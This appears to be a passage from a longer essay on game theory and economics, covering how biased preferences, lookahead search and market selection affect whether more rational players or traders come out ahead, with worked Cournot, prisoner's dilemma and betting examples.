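Traits less extreme than vengefulness can also benefit a player, and in games other than the entry game. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's view of her own payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits her. An earlier abstract of the paper attributes the benefit to the distortion's effect on how opponents play.

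In Antoine Cournot's standard model of competition, two firms each decide how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus the firms' total output. If firm 2 produces *q*<sub>2</sub>, firm 1's profit is *q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>), which is greatest when *q*<sub>1</sub> = (1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)/2. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

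Now suppose firm 1 is overconfident and always overestimates the price by 0.1, so it produces more than it should. The effect on its profit depends on whether firm 2 knows about the bias and cuts its own output in response.

| | Firm 2 knows | Firm 2 doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 0.400 | 0.383 |
| Firm 2's output | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.120 | 0.109 |

When firm 2 doesn't know about the bias, it lowers firm 1's profit by only 0.0025, because small changes near the best output hardly affect profit. This loss is proportional to the square of the bias, so a bias a tenth as large causes a hundredth of the loss. The gain from making firm 2 cut its output is roughly proportional to the bias itself, and a bias a tenth as large still produces about an eighth of the gain. A small enough bias therefore raises firm 1's average profit even if rivals rarely notice it.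 If firm 1 knows each time whether its rival has noticed, a bias of 0.1 raises average profit when the rival notices more than about 22 per cent of the time, and a bias of 0.01 does so when the rival notices more than about 2 per cent of the time. This fits the claim by Heifetz and colleagues that payoff-maximisers need not prevail when others observe preferences imperfectly.

The theorem proves that some distortion helps, but a particular person's distortion may not. In the Cournot game, a firm does worse than an unbiased firm if it underestimates the price, whether or not its rival knows about the bias, or if it overestimates the price by more than 0.5.

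Mistaken beliefs about how a game works can help a player in the same way. He and Libgober (2020) model a society whose members learn from experience but start with different assumptions about their environment, some of them wrong. They find people with correct assumptions may do worse than people with incorrect ones.

*Evolution of Perceptions and Play* (Acemoglu and Yildiz, 2001) points out that arguments like these assume people act on their misperceptions. People who misperceive their payoffs but don't maximise what they perceive may do even better. An incumbent that sincerely believes it would enjoy a price war scares off entrants. If one enters anyway, an incumbent that still holds the belief earns 1 by yielding, instead of −1 by fighting. As in the entry game, the bias helps because of how others react to it, and acting on it lowers the player's payoff.

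The overconfident firm's advantage also shrinks if its rival is overconfident too. When both firms have a bias of 0.1 and know it, each produces 0.367 and earns 0.098, less than the 0.111 each would earn if neither were biased. Neither firm gains by losing its bias alone, because an unbiased firm facing a biased one earns only 0.09.

### When everybody looks further ahead

These firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard example, two prisoners can each confess or stay silent, and confessing always shortens a prisoner's own sentence. Two prisoners who see this and confess serve five years each, while two who are too confused or too loyal to confess serve one year each.

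The silent prisoners are not necessarily winning. Suppose people are paired at random, and a prisoner who confesses alone goes free while her silent partner serves ten years.

| Share of people who stay silent | Average sentence for confessors | Average sentence for the silent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 9.1 years |

Within either population, confessors do much better than people who stay silent. But the silent people in the first population serve less time than the confessors in the second. So whether more rational agents do better depends on whether you compare people within one population or compare whole populations.

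The same thing can happen with foresight. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) studies players who take turns and plan a fixed number of moves ahead. In the Cournot game, a short-sighted firm chooses the output that is best for this turn. A firm that looks two moves ahead maximizes its total profit from this turn and the next, assuming that its rival will make a short-sighted reply in between. It produces more because it expects the rival to produce less in response. Its best output is 1/2 − *q*/3, where *q* is the rival's current output, compared with 1/2 − *q*/2 for a short-sighted firm.

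| | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | 0.333 each | 0.111 each |
| One looks ahead | 0.400 and 0.300 | 0.120 and 0.090 |
| Both look ahead | 0.375 each | 0.094 each |

Each firm does better by looking ahead, whatever the other does, but when both look ahead, each loses about 16 per cent of its profit. Each mistakenly expects the other to reply short-sightedly. As the firms look more moves ahead, output settles at 10.9 per cent above the short-sighted level, compared with 12.5 per cent when they look two moves ahead, so profits recover slightly but stay lower than when both firms were short-sighted.

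Customers gain when the firms lose, and Mirrokni and colleagues calculate that the total benefit to buyers and sellers rises by 5.5 per cent when both firms look two moves ahead. They also give a game in which the opposite happens. Two players each choose one of three actions, and each player's payoff is the difference that her action makes to a social total. With short-sighted players, the total always stays within a fixed factor of the best possible. If both look two moves ahead, the total is 12, while the best possible total can be arbitrarily large. But by the numbers in the example, each player gets 6 instead of 5, so only society is worse off.

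Foresight can also help everyone. Suppose you and a neighbour split the cost of a road equally. It costs 10 a year, and a new road would cost 6. If you switch alone, your share rises from 5 to 6, so you stay if you consider only your next move. If you look one move further, you see that your neighbour would then be left paying 10 and would rather join you and pay 3. You switch, your neighbour follows, and each of you saves 2. In games like this with *n* players, short-sighted choices can make the total cost *n* times the lowest possible. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that if the players look *k* moves ahead, the total is at most *n*/*k* times the lowest possible. With 12 players who look 3 moves ahead, the maximum falls from 12 times the lowest possible cost to 4 times.

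Mirrokni and colleagues find that foresight has a similar benefit in auctions where search engines sell advertising slots. Short-sighted bidding can allocate the slots so badly that their total value is a tiny fraction of what it could be. Bidders who consider the worst reply to their bid always end up with the best allocation. The researchers leave open which features of a game make foresight helpful.

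### Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

Rationality may seem more likely to help in a market, where there are too many players for any one of them to frighten the others, and economists have often argued that it does. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the argument to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the 1950s. In this argument, firms that happen to maximise profits grow and the rest run out of money, so in the long run the market looks as if everyone in it were rational. Alchian, the more careful of the two, wrote that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf", meaning that firms need only beat their actual rivals to survive.

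A simple model in Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, can be used to check this for investors. In each period, either A or B happens, and traders can buy one security that pays out if A happens and another that pays out if B happens. Each trader saves the same fraction of her wealth and divides it between the two securities in proportion to her credences. The price of each security is then the average of the traders' credences, weighted by their wealth.

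Suppose A has a probability of 0.6. One trader has the correct credence, another has a credence of 0.8, and they start with equal wealth, so the price of the first security is 0.7. If A happens, the accurate trader's share of the wealth falls from 50 to 43 per cent. If B happens, it rises to 67 per cent. Each A multiplies the ratio of her wealth to her rival's by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each B multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. After A has happened 60 times and B 40 times, she has about 35,000 times his wealth, and the price of the first security is almost exactly 0.6.

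The traders' shares of wealth change by the same formula as credences under Bayes' rule, with each trader in the place of a hypothesis. So the market is limited in the same way as the bettor who had never considered alternating tosses. If nobody has the right belief, the wealth goes to whoever is least wrong. For example, if the true probability is 0.6, a trader with a credence of 0.5 would eventually take the wealth of one with a credence of 0.8, and the price would settle at 0.5.

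Accuracy isn't all that counts. In this kind of market, a trader survives only if nobody has a higher survival index, which is

log β − Σ *p* × log(*p*/*c*).

Here β is the trader's discount factor, meaning how much she values consumption one period later relative to consumption now. The sum runs over the possible events, where *p* is an event's true probability and *c* is her credence in it. The sum measures how far her beliefs are from the truth, and it is 0 if they are correct. Suppose one trader has accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.97, while a more patient trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and a credence of 0.65 in A. Their indices are −0.030 and −0.026, so the patient trader ends up with everything and the accurate one with nothing.

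She needn't regret it, because she preferred to spend more early on. Traders who vanish because of false beliefs are different, since they gave up wealth in the cases that happened in return for wealth in cases they wrongly expected.

Selection by wealth can also be very slow. If all traders are equally patient, an accurate trader should take about 22 periods to become ten times as rich as a rival with a credence of 0.8, and about 430 periods if the rival's credence is 0.65.

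In *If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley proved that markets select for accurate beliefs under fairly general conditions. The main conditions are that traders are equally patient, total wealth stays within limits, and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every future event that matters to them. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives under these conditions.

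When markets are incomplete, accurate traders can lose. Suppose some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. The accurate traders see that it is a poor investment. If they have nothing better to invest in and no way to bet against the optimists, they may sensibly save less and spend more now. The optimists go on saving and end up with all the wealth. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that markets can also fail to select for accurate traders when consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that selection works if either traders' endowments or their risk aversion is bounded, but conclude that the result can't be extended much further.

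Whether traders with wrong beliefs win also depends on whether you measure winning by average wealth or by survival. Blume and Easley describe a 1990 model in which such traders earn higher expected returns because they take more risk, and they object that expected returns don't determine who survives. Suppose someone can repeatedly stake any part of her money on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth after ten bets is 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.2 times what she started with. If she stakes a fifth each time, it is only about 1.5 times. But if she stakes everything, she has a more than 99 per cent chance of ending with nothing. The higher average comes entirely from the 0.6 per cent chance that she wins every bet and ends with 1,024 times her original wealth.

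Firms face a similar conflict. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that pay dividends to their owners. A firm that maximises the expected value of those dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually. Firms that keep more in reserve than is best for their owners have a chance of lasting forever. After long enough, nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that didn't maximise profits.
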